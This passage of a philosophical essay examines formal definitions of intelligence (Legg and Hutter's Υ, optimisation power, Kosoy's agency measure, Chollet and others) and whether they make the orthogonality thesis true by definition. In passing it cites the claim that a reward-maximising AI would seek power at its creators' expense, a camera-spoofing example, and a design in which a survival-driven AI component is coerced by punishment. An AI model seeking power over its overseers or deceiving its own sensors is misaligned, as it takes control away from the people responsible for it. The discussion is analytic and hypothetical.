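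### Rewards and punishments

The original scale has no point below which an agent counts as doing badly, because all rewards are zero or more. The minimiser gets a low positive score, and an agent that is only incompetent may too. Alexander and Hutter change this by letting environments punish agents with negative rewards. Rewards and the expected total in any environment now both range from −1 to 1.

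Their version allows negative intelligence, which they expect to be the main objection to it. They reply that if intelligence is the ability to extract large rewards on average, an agent that extracts large punishments should have negative intelligence. That reply is fair if we accept that definition of intelligence.

Their construction relies on mirror images, which they call duals. The dual of an agent does whatever the original would do if every reward in its history had the opposite sign. The dual of an environment swaps rewards and punishments. An agent's dual in the environment's dual takes the same actions as the original agent in the original environment, and its total reward is the same size with the opposite sign.

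For the overall scores to mirror each other too, every environment must have the same weight as its dual. An arbitrary reference machine does not guarantee this, but Alexander and Hutter show how to modify one so that it does. Every program must start with the keyword POS or NEG, and the machine reverses the rewards if the keyword is NEG. Each program for an environment then has a counterpart of the same length for the dual. Legg and Veness had already used the first bit of each program this way in their practical test. Alexander and Hutter see the keyword as removing a bias, because treating positive numbers as good is only a convention.

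With such a machine, Υ(dual of π) = −Υ(π) for every agent π. This is because the dual agent earns in any environment the negative of what π earns in that environment's dual. Both environments appear in the sum with the same weight, so the dual agent's total is the negative of π's.

Any agent that ignores rewards therefore scores exactly 0. Reversing the rewards doesn't change what it does, so it is its own dual, and its score must equal its negative. If it does well in some environment by luck, it does equally badly in the dual environment, and the two results cancel.

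We can make the button game symmetric by giving the dud button a reward of −2^(−k) instead of 0. The two possible environments are then each other's duals, and the minimiser is the reward seeker's dual. The reward seeker gets a total reward of 1 if A is the good button. If A is the bad one, it gets −1/2 first and then a total of 1/2 from later presses, which sums to 0. The table shows each agent's average in both versions, and the last column omits the minus sign.

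| Agent | Original game | With punishments | Ignoring the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward seeker | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Random agent | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Symbol seeker | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward minimiser | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Symmetry gives the scale a meaningful zero, so a negative score means that the agent does worse than one that ignores reward. Alexander and Hutter point out that this need not hold without symmetry. A reference machine could give most of the weight to an environment where every agent gets a reward of 1, and then every agent would score above zero, including the minimiser.

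But symmetry also extends the symbol seeker's problem to every agent that ignores reward. Alexander and colleagues think it reasonable for a measure of intelligence to give such agents 0. This is surely right for an agent that blindly repeats one action, but the same rule covers every agent that is pursuing some other goal instead. An agent that could make paperclips with great ingenuity in any world, but ignored the reward signal, would score the same as one that always pressed B.

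A real paperclip maker might use the reward signal to learn how its surroundings work. It would then not be strictly ignoring rewards, so the theorem would not apply and its score might be somewhat above or below zero. I see no reason why that score would reflect how good the agent was at making paperclips.

### Ignoring the sign

The minimiser's case, at least, has an obvious remedy. Alexander and Hutter suggest that one might take the absolute value of the score, as in the last column of the table. This assumes that an agent with a negative score wants punishment. They say that taking the absolute value would fit Bostrom's orthogonality thesis better, but they regard the two versions as equally valid measures of different things. The ordinary score measures performance, and the absolute value measures the ability to push reward consistently to an extreme, whether high or low.

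Taking the absolute value gives the minimiser the same score as the reward seeker but leaves the symbol seeker at 0. An agent can then score well by pursuing either of two goals instead of one, but both goals are about reward.

Even then, the agent has to be consistent. Imagine an agent that tosses a coin at the start of each game and plays the whole game as either the reward seeker or the minimiser. Alexander and colleagues prove that such an agent's score is the average of its components' scores. In the symmetric button game, that is the average of 0.5 and −0.5, which is 0. The agent pursues one of the two goals as well as anyone could in every game, but over many games it scores the same as an agent that presses at random, and the absolute value of its score is also 0.

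The two kinds of wayward agent also differ in practice. If we knew that an agent's score was negative, we could get good performance out of it by reversing its rewards. This may be hard to know, since Alexander and Hutter construct a symmetric reference machine for which no program can reliably work out whether an agent's score is positive or negative, and they leave open whether any symmetric machine avoids the problem. Reversing the rewards wouldn't work on the symbol seeker, because it neither seeks nor avoids reward.

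### Skill and willingness

Υ measures success at assigned goals, which depends on both how skilled an agent is and how willing it is to pursue reward. A score near chance can come from an agent with no skill or from a very skilled one that wants something else. A score far below chance is good evidence of skill.

Legg and Hutter warn that people may design tests biased towards human "sensory, motor, and motivational systems". Psychologists who test animals know that motivation can affect performance. A rat that has just eaten may do badly in a maze that it could easily solve when hungry, but the experimenter can wait and test it again. Υ has no equivalent of this retest, because its definition assumes that the agent wants the reward.

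For the measure's original purpose, this is often harmless. Apart from the random agent, all the programs Legg and Veness tested were learning algorithms designed to seek reward. Their willingness to seek it was the same, so differences in their scores can only have come from how well they learned and planned. Genewein and colleagues similarly say that AIXI is a learning algorithm and should be compared with an architecture together with its training algorithm, rather than with an already trained language model.

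The assumption fails when agents differ in what they want, and the orthogonality thesis is about such agents. On Bostrom's graph, the reward seeker, the symbol seeker and the minimiser could have the same intelligence and different goals. Υ gives them three different scores in the button game because it counts part of the difference between their goals as a difference in intelligence.

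## Definitions that use the agent's own goal or no goal

An own-goal definition would judge the symbol seeker by how often it saw the symbol, and the minimiser by how little reward it collected. Both would get credit for skill that Υ misses. Such a definition needs a scale for comparing success at different goals. It also needs a way to find out what the agent's goal is, which is much harder.

### Putting weights on goals

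Ben Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, modified Legg and Hutter's measure to suit people and practical AI systems, which are partly general and partly specialised. His "pragmatic general intelligence" is an agent's ability to achieve goals in environments, relative to one set of weights over environments and another over goals. In Legg and Hutter's notation, with ν(μ) for the weight of an environment and γ(g) for the weight of a goal, this comes to

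Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) · γ(g) · V(μ, g, π)

where V(μ, g, π) is how well agent π does at goal g in environment μ, and the sum runs over every pair of environment and goal. The weights need not come from simplicity. They could instead describe the situations and tasks that a particular species or program actually meets. Goertzel also has an "efficient" version, which adjusts the score for the computing resources that the agent uses.

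Suppose the only goals in the original button game are to collect the reward and to see the symbol, and that seeing the symbol in cycle k is worth 2^(−k), just like the reward. The symbol seeker scores 1 for the symbol and 0.5 for the reward. The reward seeker scores 0.75 for the reward. It sees the symbol only if A is the dud, and then only from its second press on, so it averages 0.25 for the symbol. With equal weights on the two goals, the symbol seeker leads 0.75 to 0.5. If the reward gets 90 per cent of the weight, the reward seeker leads 0.7 to 0.55.

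Goertzel's measure becomes an own-goal definition only if γ puts all its weight on the agent's actual goal. The symbol seeker then scores 1 and the reward seeker 0.75, but the symbol seeker scores higher only because its goal is easier. An own-goal measure therefore has to account for how hard each goal is.

### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky's proposal in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) does this by asking how rare it is for things to turn out so well. We rank all the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and count those that are at least as good, in its eyes, as the one it got. Its optimisation power, in bits, is

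log₂ (number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the actual one)

If one in 1,024 possible outcomes is at least as good as the one the agent achieved, the agent has exerted 10 bits of optimisation, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰.

Ten light switches have 1,024 possible settings. Someone who wants all the lights on and gets that scores 10 bits. If one light stays off, 11 settings are at least as good (all on, or any one off), and the score falls to about 6.5 bits. Someone who wants all the lights off and gets that also scores 10 bits. The formula uses the agent's goal only to rank outcomes, so an agent with the opposite goal can score just as high.

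Counting every setting equally assumes that each would be equally likely if the agent did nothing. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, which reviews several measures of this kind, explicitly includes this default distribution. The choice of default can change the score greatly. If a single master switch controls 30 lights, someone who flicks it scores 30 bits if we count every combination of lights, but one bit if we count the positions of the switch. An early reader complained that the measure depends mainly on the size of the space of possibilities.

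Another reader asked how optimisation power differs from wealth, which also helps people to reach unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with raw bits of optimisation in a single domain. He defines it as "efficient cross-domain optimization", so an intelligent agent has to achieve many bits in many domains without using too many resources. Applying this definition requires deciding which domains count.

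### Random rivals

A single good outcome may be luck. The researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel avoid this by comparing policies instead of outcomes. Their definition, in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021), is part of a theory of agents that regard themselves as part of the physical world, but its central idea does not depend on that theory. It takes a *utility function* U, which gives every possible history of actions and observations a number for how much the agent wants it. (Kosoy and Appel use a loss function, which is the same thing with the sign reversed.) In simplified form, the intelligence of π relative to U is

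g(π | U) = −log₂ (probability that a random rival does at least as well as π at U)

The rival policies come from a fixed mixture, and "does at least as well" means having at least as much expected utility under a fixed prior over what the world is like.

In ten rounds of the coin-guessing game with coins that the players know to be fair, nothing that happens in one round helps with the next. A policy is therefore a list of ten guesses, and there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible lists. Suppose every list is an equally likely rival. A player who wants money scores log₂ 59,049, or about 15.8 bits, by guessing "one" every time, because no other list has expected winnings as high. The contrary player wants to be wrong, and the 1,024 lists made up of "none" and "two" are equally good for that, so he scores only 5.8 bits with any of them.

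The two players know the same odds, and neither could do any better at his own goal, but their scores differ by ten bits because a random rival is much more likely to find a perfect strategy for losing. Adjusting for difficulty therefore creates another problem, since a player with an easy goal cannot show how much he knows.

### Every policy is optimal for some goal

We can only score an agent with these measures if we know its goal. With an animal, a stranger or an unfamiliar machine, we may know only its behaviour. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to infer goals from behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) cites a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell for this approach.

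The simplest obstacle is a constant reward. If every history is worth the same to an agent, every policy is optimal, so any behavior is consistent with the agent not caring about anything.

Ruling out constant rewards does not help much. For any policy π, we can define a utility function U that gives a history 1 if every action in it is one that π might have taken at that point, and 0 otherwise. Then:

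1. No policy can have an expected utility above 1, because U is never more than 1.
2. An agent that follows π only ever takes actions that π might take, so its utility is certain to be 1 in any environment.
3. So π is optimal for U, whatever the environment and whatever the prior.

Kosoy (2023) uses the same construction in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* to show why naive attempts to infer a policy's goal fail. A rock is optimal for the goal of lying still, just as AIXI's twin sister is optimal for the goal of doing exactly what it does.

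Suppose we define an agent's intelligence as its success at its own goal, and take that goal to be whichever one best fits its behaviour. If we measure success by expected utility on a scale from 0 to 1, every agent scores 1 and so is maximally intelligent. Measuring success in bits does not prevent this. The table gives scores for the ten-round coin game, including a third player who has no aim and just repeats "none, one, two".

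| Player | Goal of winning money | Player's real goal | Goal of giving exactly these guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "one", wants money | 15.8 bits | 15.8 bits | 15.8 bits |
| Always says "none", wants to be wrong | 0 bits | 5.8 bits | 15.8 bits |
| Repeats "none, one, two", has no aim | 0.5 bits | (no goal) | 15.8 bits |

The last column is the same for everyone because only one list in 59,049 matches a given list exactly, which gives 15.8 bits, the highest possible score in this game. The bit measure does handle constant rewards, because nothing can advance such a goal, so every rival does equally well and the score is 0.

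Yudkowsky raised this difficulty for his own measure. He asked how we know that no mind wanted the exact random-looking sequence we get from 30 coin flips. He answered that we should speak of a mind and its wants only when doing so lets us describe what happens more briefly than we otherwise could. If a coin always lands heads, adding that it *wants* to land heads makes the description longer and predicts nothing new.

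### Why simplicity does not settle the goal

Yudkowsky's answer relies on Occam's razor, which rules out many silly goals. But in 2018 Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to identify what an agent wants. They argued that behaviour depends on both a goal and a *planner*, the agent's way of turning its goal into actions, and that we see only the combined result.

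The reward minimiser could be a perfect planner that wants as little reward as possible, or a perfectly backward planner that wants as much reward as possible and always picks the worst available way to get it. Both hypotheses predict the same button press in every situation, so watching the agent for longer, or in new environments, will never tell them apart. Simplicity hardly distinguishes them either, because adding "do the opposite" to both the planner and the goal turns one hypothesis into the other and takes only a few bits.

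Simplicity can even favour a bad explanation. A goal and a planner together determine the agent's policy, so any description of the pair also describes the policy, and cannot be much shorter than the policy's shortest description. One possible explanation is that the agent wants to behave exactly as it does and is good at getting what it wants. Stating this takes only a description of the policy and a few fixed words, so it is about as short as an explanation can be. An accurate account of a person's real desires and the mistakes they make in pursuing them could easily be longer.

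To infer an agent's goal from its behaviour, we need an assumption about how well it plans, and we cannot get that assumption from the behaviour itself. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* describes a method by Orseau and colleagues (2018) that assumes an agent takes the best action for its goal, apart from occasional random actions. The method works well for agents that fit this assumption, but for a backward planner, which picks the worst actions for its goal, it would infer the opposite goal.

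### Charging for the goal

Kosoy disagrees with Armstrong and Mindermann that it is essentially impossible to infer goals from behaviour alone. Her 2023 measure, which she calls a measure of agency, does not take the goal as given. It searches over goals and subtracts from the score the cost of describing each one:

g(π) = the highest value, over all U and M, of [K(simplest policy that does at least as well as π at U) − K(U, M)]

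Here K is Kolmogorov complexity, U is a computable utility function, and M is a reference machine whose universal prior represents the agent's beliefs. The first term is the length of the shortest program that matches the agent's success. The second is the number of bits needed to state the goal and the beliefs. If stating them takes 300 bits, and no program shorter than 2,000 bits does as well as the agent, the agent scores at least 1,700. A high score thus requires a goal that is much easier to describe than to achieve.

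A policy π scores about zero or less on this measure under the goal of doing exactly what π does. Describing that goal requires describing π, so the second term is about K(π). The first term is at most K(π), because π is itself a policy that does as well as π. The aimless coin-guesser, whose policy is just "repeat none, one, two", cannot score much above zero under any goal, because a computable policy's score is at most about K(π), which is small for such a short policy.

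Simplicity also matters in the choice of rivals. Readers worked this out in the comments on *PreDCA*, an account of a safety proposal by Kosoy that uses these ideas. If all sequences of actions are equally likely rivals, the best explanation of a person is a utility function that rewards only an exact copy of that person's behaviour. Each further action specified makes the function only slightly more complex, but makes a random match several times less likely. If the rivals come from a simplicity prior instead, an exact copy of the person has a probability of about 2^(−K(π)), and the gain from specifying every action disappears.

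At the top of the scale, the measure works as an own-goal definition should. AIXI gets an infinite score because no program of any length collects as much reward. By the same argument with the rewards reversed, its reward-minimizing twin also gets an infinite score, although it has the lowest Υ of any agent.

The measure does less well further down the scale of intelligence. The formula counts the length of programs but not their running time. A program that searched every possible line of play would be very short and, with unlimited time, would play chess better than Deep Blue. The shortest program that matches Deep Blue is therefore hardly longer than the rules of chess, which a description of the goal has to include anyway, so Deep Blue gets almost no credit for its chess. Kosoy accepts that the measure inherits AIXI's problems, including that it ignores computing resources, and expects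 to have to replace K with something that counts them.

It is also unclear whether the goal with the highest score is the agent's real goal. A comment on *PreDCA* compares two goals we might attribute to people. One is happiness as measured by certain chemical states in the brain, and the other is a fuller idea of happiness, on which keeping everyone blissful in a vat would be bad. An ordinary person's behaviour serves both about equally well, so a preference for simplicity favours the cruder goal.

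Kosoy conjectured that if a policy is ideal for two utility functions, the functions must be nearly equivalent, but she later marked the conjecture as false in the form she stated. Other versions may still be true. Her utility functions also depend only on what the agent does and observes, which, as she says, leaves out agents that care about things they never see, such as the number of paperclips in the universe.

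Finally, the formula assumes that agents are good at getting what they want, because it picks the goal that gives the agent the highest score after the penalty. Someone who wants to win at chess but always loses may get a low score, or a higher one for some other goal that the losing moves happen to serve. This is reasonable for measuring how strongly a system steers towards some goal, whatever it is, but it doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann's question of what the agent wants.

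### Efficiency at learning

Capacity definitions avoid the search for the agent's goal by measuring what it is able to do. The AI researcher François Chollet gave an influential one in 2019. As *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) reports it, intelligence is how efficiently a learner converts what it already knows, together with its experience, into new skills. As a rough formula,

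intelligence = new skill ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

If two people with the same prior knowledge reach the same standard at an unfamiliar board game, one after 10 games and the other after 1,000, the first is more intelligent on this definition. Deep Blue played chess superbly but does poorly on this definition because its engineers built in most of its skill, which therefore counts as prior knowledge.

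The formula does not include a goal, but skill is always skill at something, and in a board game that normally means winning. A learner who preferred losing might become very good at it in 10 games, yet appear to have learned nothing if judged by wins. We could also count skill at losing and at every other aim a player might have, but then we would have to choose weights over goals, as in Goertzel's measure. Alternatively, we could ask what the learner would achieve if it were trying to win. This is closer to what people usually mean by ability, but a test can only show it if the learner tries.

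### Counting outputs

Kang-Sin Choi's *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* goes further in removing goals. It defines the intelligence density of a system S as

I(S) = log N(S) ÷ C(S)

where C(S) is the length of the system's full description in bits. N(S) is the number of independent outputs it can produce in response to different inputs, and two outputs are independent if neither helps to predict the other. A rock gives more or less the same response to everything, so N is about 1 and its density is about 0. A logic gate has two possible outputs and takes about four bits to describe, which gives it a density of 1/4.

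A table of all the products of single-digit numbers has 100 entries of about seven bits each, so its density is log₂ 100 ÷ 700, or about 0.01. Bigger tables have even lower densities. A general multiplication program stays the same length however long the numbers get, so its density keeps rising as we allow longer ones. Choi says that such a system *knows* its domain, while the table has only memorised it.

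This gives Choi an answer to Block's objection, and Legg and Hutter have none. A table with a stored reply for every possible 100-word conversation, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words, would need 10⁴⁰⁰ entries, so its density would be around 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ however well it conversed. Unlike Υ, Choi's measure depends on what is inside the system as well as on its behaviour.

N(S) counts different outputs, whether or not they are correct, so a short program that turned each pair of numbers into a different string of gibberish could produce as many outputs as the multiplication program. Choi therefore also requires that a system that knows its domain give correct outputs, and limits the argument to domains where it is possible to specify what is correct. This is easy for multiplication. In chess, "correct" could mean legal, but then a player who tries to lose is as correct as a champion. It could also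 mean likely to win, but then Choi's requirement sets the player a goal, just as a reward does.

*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) starts with a measure that doesn't depend on goals, then explicitly adds goals in a second. The first measure divides an agent's "causal work", roughly how much it reshapes its surroundings, by the amount of information it irreversibly processes. An agent that does 100 units of causal work while irreversibly processing 20 bits would score 5. But mere disruption also counts as causal work, so the second measure includes only the work that serves "externally specified goals". If 30 of the 100 units do so, the second score is 1.5. It is hard to see the first measure as intelligence without the second.

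*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) defines intelligence as a system's capacity to acquire, compress and use "useful" internal structure with limited resources. Structure is useful if, among other things, it helps the system choose better actions or keep viable futures open. The word "useful" makes the definition depend on a goal, because actions are better only by some standard. Keeping futures open is a poor standard for an agent whose final goal is to switch itself off.

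### Prediction

Skill at prediction may be the best candidate for a capacity that does not depend on goals. The money-maker and the contrary guesser both expect exactly one head half the time, so they get the same score for prediction. Whether a prediction comes true is also a standard of success that does not seem to belong to any particular agent.

Joseph Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six kinds of definition, including IQ tests, reward optimisation and learning efficiency. He finds that those based on prediction explain a lot and are practical to test, but do not adequately explain how predictions lead to behaviour and benefits. A system could predict everything accurately and never act on its predictions. His own definition, the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, therefore combines the ability to predict the future accurately with the ability to benefit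 from those predictions. The contrary guesser benefits from knowing the odds only if being wrong counts as a benefit. If it does, applying Chen's definition requires knowing what the player wants, so it is an own-goal definition. If benefit means money, the payouts again set the goal.

*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* compares five established definitions of intelligence, including Legg and Hutter's and Chollet's, and argues that prediction alone meets none of them. A definition based on prediction also requires someone to decide which events an agent should be able to predict. We would then have to find out what the agent predicts. We could ask the contrary player how many heads he expects, but he may enjoy giving wrong answers to that question too. If we infer his predictions from his guesses instead, "none" every time suggests that he has misjudged the odds, unless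 we already know that he is trying to lose.

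## Whether orthogonality follows from the definition

Someone who suspects that the orthogonality thesis is true by definition could spell out the suspicion like this:

1. Intelligence is average success over goals.
2. The average gives no goal a special place.
3. So an agent's level of intelligence implies nothing about which goal the agent has.
4. So, by definition, more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.

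The word "goal" changes meaning between the second line and the third. The goals in the average are the ones that agents face in a test, but the thesis is about the goal that an agent has. A temp agency might rate its staff by how well they do in whatever jobs it sends them to, counting every job equally. The rating favours no job, but it does favour people who are willing to do the jobs. Someone who secretly writes a novel at every office will get a poor rating.

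The last step also has a gap. If a level of intelligence implied nothing about an agent's goal, the definition would not rule out any combination of the two, but something else still might. The definition of "bachelor", for example, allows a bachelor thirty metres tall, but human bones rule one out. How serious these gaps are depends on whose goals the definition counts.

### When the tester sets the goals

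Υ averages over goals that the environment sets, and on this definition the conclusion is false. An agent gets the top score only if it is optimal for the weighted mixture of all computable environments. That mixture gives some probability to every finite sequence of observations and rewards, because some program produces each one. So a top scorer must maximise expected reward in every situation, however strange, and can choose freely only between actions that are equally good for reward.

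An agent that scores just below the maximum can have a wider range of goals. With rewards discounted by 5 per cent a cycle, Leike and Hutter's look-up table scores within 0.01 of AIXI by copying it for only 90 cycles. An agent that wants paperclips only from the ninety-first cycle onwards could do the same, then make paperclips forever, and still be almost maximally intelligent, but an agent that wants them from the start usually can't be.

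Most goals are of the impatient kind, and for many of them the measure allows hardly any variation in intelligence. When rewards and punishments are symmetric, every agent that ignores reward scores exactly 0, whatever its goal and however well it achieves it. A reward minimiser does even worse, because its score falls as its planning improves.

Legg and Hutter stipulate that an agent's goal is to get as much reward as possible. If we take that literally, every agent has the same final goal, and the goal axis of Bostrom's graph has only one point. The orthogonality thesis is then ill-formed rather than false, because it is about how freely final goals can vary, and there is only one.

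We could instead use "the agent's goal" to mean whatever the environment rewards. Any agent can then be paired with any goal, because we can put any agent in any environment. This is the only version of the thesis that the four-line argument proves, and it is a fact about what testers can do. Putting an agent in an environment does not by itself make the agent want what the environment rewards.

Finally, Υ depends only on behaviour, so it does not rule out the claim that an agent scoring as high as AIXI really wants paperclips but is very bad at getting them. But this would be a goal in name only, because it never affects what the agent does. Bostrom suggests that an agent may not "have" a set of motivations at all unless they are integrated with the way it makes decisions.

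### Reward as a means

A defender of the thesis might reply that an agent that wants paperclips can still pursue reward, since people often work hard at things they do not care about. Armstrong describes someone with a gun to their head, whose final goal is not to get shot and who therefore attends to every detail of what the gunman wants. He also mentions employees who design weapons or write emotional press releases they disagree with because they want money for their own purposes. If collecting reward led to more paperclips, a paperclip maximiser would have as much reason to collect it as AIXI does.

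This works in a narrow case. Suppose an agent expects 100 paperclips for each unit of reward and none from any other source. The policy that earns the most reward on average also earns the most paperclips, so the agent will act as AIXI does and get the same score.

The number of paperclips per unit of reward has to be constant, though. Suppose the agent gets one large box of paperclips if its total reward reaches 0.6, and nothing otherwise. One action gives a reward of 0.5 for certain. Another gives 0.7 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.42. A reward maximiser takes the certain 0.5, but the paperclip maximiser gambles, which lowers its score.

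Υ also adds up results from every computable environment, and in most of them the agent cannot exchange reward for paperclips. To have a reason to seek reward there, it would have to believe that the exchange happens outside the test, as a student who finds Latin boring may expect a scholarship for doing well in it. No exchange would give an agent a reason to seek reward if its final goal is to receive as little reward as possible.

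Even where the reply succeeds, it requires abandoning Υ as a measure of intelligence. Armstrong points out that the gun does not change its victim's intelligence or ability. But it would change the victim's Υ, which could be close to chance before the gunman arrived and very high afterwards. Anyone who finds Armstrong's remark obvious is using a capacity definition, on which intelligence is what an agent could do if it had a reason to try.

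### An agent for every goal

Definitions that judge an agent by its own goals avoid this trouble. They judge the paperclip maker by how well it makes paperclips, so agents that care about reward no longer count as more intelligent by definition. But this does not prove the orthogonality thesis, because we would still have to show that for each goal there could be an agent that is very successful at it.

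Armstrong starts with idealised agents. He argues that we can pair any measurable goal with a reward signal by rewarding the agent only when it achieves the goal. AIXI, the best possible reward maximiser, works with any such signal. Alternatively, we could imagine a computer with unlimited power that sits outside the universe and forecasts its future, like Laplace's demon. An agent inside the universe could then pursue any measurable goal by following the computer's advice. Armstrong concludes that the thesis seems true in this extreme theoretical case.

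The argument from AIXI does not quite establish orthogonality, because AIXI's final goal is the reward signal. It makes paperclips only while that is the best way to get reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, note that AIXI models only agents that maximise an external reward. They add that such an agent would arguably seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards the creators chose. A true paperclip maximiser would need to maximise paperclips instead of reward.

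Such an agent is easy to write down. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) defines an agent by its prior, the actions and observations available to it, and a utility function with values between 0 and 1. After any history, the agent takes the action with the highest expected value. AIXI is the special case whose utility comes from reward. If we change only the utility function, we get an agent with different goals that has the same initial beliefs and plans just as well.

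The new utility function has to settle some matters that the reward signal used to settle, such as the value of histories that end. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 in each cycle, while a risky one gives 2 but has an even chance of ending the game before the reward arrives. The reward in cycle t is multiplied by 2^(−t). If a history that ends is worth the reward collected so far, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth only 2/3. But an agent with the same accurate beliefs about the odds would value the risky policy at 2 if it valued a history cut short as highly as if it had run its full course.

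We also need to know that a best policy exists, and this takes a proof. Leike and Hutter state conditions under which one always does for reward. Rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the agent must have finitely many possible actions and perceptions, and the discounted weights of all the cycles must have a finite sum. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose there are two actions and two possible perceptions. A plan for three cycles has to cover seven situations: one at the start, two after the first perception and four after the second. That makes 2⁷ = 128 possible plans, one of which must be the best (or tie for best). The number is finite for any number of cycles.
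2. Rewards are bounded and the weights have a finite sum, so everything after the first k cycles can add only a limited amount. This amount shrinks towards zero as k grows.
3. The best plans for 3 cycles, 4 cycles, 5 cycles and so on therefore come closer and closer to the best possible result. Infinitely many of them start with the same action. Infinitely many of those also respond to the first perception in the same way, and so on without end. Following these shared choices gives a complete policy that does as well as any policy can.

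Wyeth and Hutter extend the result to agents with any *continuous* utility function. A utility function is continuous if a long enough opening stretch of a history determines that history's utility as precisely as we like. Without continuity, even a clearly defined goal may have no optimal policy. In their example, an agent gets a reward only the first time it takes a certain action, and the undiscounted reward for doing so in cycle t is 1 − 1/t. Taking the action in cycle 10 earns 0.9, and taking it in cycle 100 earns 0.99. An agent that never takes the action gets nothing, but an agent that takes it would always have earned more by waiting another cycle.

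For idealised agents, the own-goal version of the thesis rests on a theorem with conditions, and someone could understand the word "intelligent" without knowing whether the theorem is true. The theorem is not deep. An agent here can be any rule, computable or not, so whenever success has an upper limit, some rule comes as close as we like to the best that rules can do, by the definition of an upper limit. Even in the waiting game, an agent that acts in cycle 1,000 gets 0.999. The suspicion of triviality is strongest for these idealised agents and much weaker for agents that have to run on real computers.

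Even the best agent for a goal may be very bad at achieving it. Yudkowsky mentions the goal of making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. Every policy is optimal for this goal, because every policy fails completely. Another of his examples is a goal that is possible in principle but hopeless in practice: the agent wants a digital description of the quantum state of the universe to give 0 as often as possible when put through SHA-512, a standard function for scrambling data.

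Very easy goals also cause problems if we measure success against random rivals. In ten rounds of the coin game, a player who wants to lose can score at most 5.8 bits, while one who wants to win can score 15.8. On a definition like this, how intelligent an agent can be depends on its goal, so the thesis is false of that game. A wider range of situations might give the player who wants to lose more opportunities to show skill.

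Finally, these theorems cover only goals about the agent's own history of actions and perceptions. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about AIXI-tl, a computable version of AIXI, which can care only about its sense data, such as a reward signal. It would not be easy to make it care about creating huge diamonds. An agent that only wants its camera to show diamonds could satisfy that goal by hanging a photograph of them in front of the lens. Yudkowsky does not count this against the thesis, which requires only that some possible agent wants real diamonds. But the theorems do not show that such an agent is possible.

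### From ideal agents to possible ones

Armstrong has an ingenious argument for getting from ideal agents to ones that could exist. He imagines giving an AIXI-like agent with some goal G the task of designing an AI that could run in our world and achieve G. The AI it designs could exist even though the designer could not. So if there could be no effective agent with goal G, even a designer with unlimited intelligence would have to fail, and so would a highly motivated human society with huge resources and a million years to work on the problem.

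The superhuman designer adds less than it seems to, because it would find the best AI for G that our world allows, and the critic disputes whether that AI would be any good. The human society is more persuasive. Armstrong points out that we could regard the society itself as an algorithm pursuing G, and that a motivated society's inability to pursue G effectively would contradict everything we know about people. The people need not care about G. He suggests that a powerful being might offer them great rewards for designing the AI and threaten to destroy them if they failed.

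Armstrong considers the thesis "trivially true" of one kind of AI, which maximises a utility function that its programmers have written into it, because they could replace that function with any other. But this follows from the AI's design, and a goal-independent definition of intelligence doesn't imply that intelligent systems are designed this way. Armstrong notes that neural networks, genetic algorithms and human beings are not, and he gives separate arguments for them. One is that if people can build human-level AI, they could probably give it any goal that some human being has had, and human goals range from those of saints to those of serial killers.

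Armstrong also proposes building the gunman and the victim into a single AI. A simple component would measure the system's progress towards a goal and punish the rest of the system if it made too little. The rest would only need to be about as capable as a person and value its own survival above all. The whole system would then pursue that goal, whatever it was, and he expects a humanlike victim would soon adopt the goal as its own.

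Even when a system's goal can be replaced, the system may pursue the new goal less well. A car's route planner can find the shortest route between two towns almost instantly on a map with millions of junctions. Suppose we changed its goal to finding the *longest* route that never passes through the same junction twice. Nobody knows a method that reliably solves this problem in a reasonable time on large maps, so the program would be bad at its new goal. This does not refute the thesis, because the new problem is harder for everyone, but any careful statement of the thesis has to allow for such cases.

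### Paid to make paperclips

Yudkowsky splits the orthogonality thesis into two forms. The weak form is that for any tractable goal, meaning one where it is feasible to work out how to achieve it, some possible agent pursues it well. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, complicated or inefficient, and that the only difficulty in its thinking is working out which actions would achieve the goal. A route planner that struggles to find the longest route would not be a counterexample, because the difficulty lies in the longest-route problem itself.

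He argues for both with a story. An alien comes to Earth and credibly offers us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special intellectual difficulty in making a great many, and we would not forget to grow food and eat in the meantime. We would need to work out how many paperclips a given policy would produce and how to find a policy that produces many. The answers to these factual questions do not depend on why we ask them. So there could be an agent that answers them equally well and makes paperclips without payment, because it wants paperclips.

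On a capacity definition like Bostrom's, where intelligence is skill at prediction and planning, the orthogonality thesis amounts to the claim that the same skill can serve different goals. The definition names no goal, but it leaves open whether that skill can be used to make paperclips. Yudkowsky's example of an alien who offers to pay us for paperclips gives us a reason to think it can. He would not need the example if "skill at planning" simply meant "skill that works for any goal".

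One could object that the people in the story are good at making paperclips only because they have human traits such as curiosity, which helps them do science. An agent that wanted nothing but paperclips might take no interest in electromagnetism and never discover how to build better machines. Yudkowsky replies that the agent only has to understand, at least as well as we do, why research is useful later. It would then do science for the sake of paperclips. This is a good reply if the agent already has that understanding, but it does not show that an agent could have acquired it without being curious. The weak form is only about whether such an agent could exist, though, so how it acquired the understanding does not matter much.

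Armstrong's discussion of Oracles gives another argument that skill is separable from goals. An Oracle is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, such as what a policy would lead to. If we could build one, we could connect it to a human-level AI with goal G. The human-level AI would ask about the results of its options and choose the best one for G, so the combined system would be a superintelligent agent with goal G. Anyone who rejects the thesis must therefore think Oracles are impossible.

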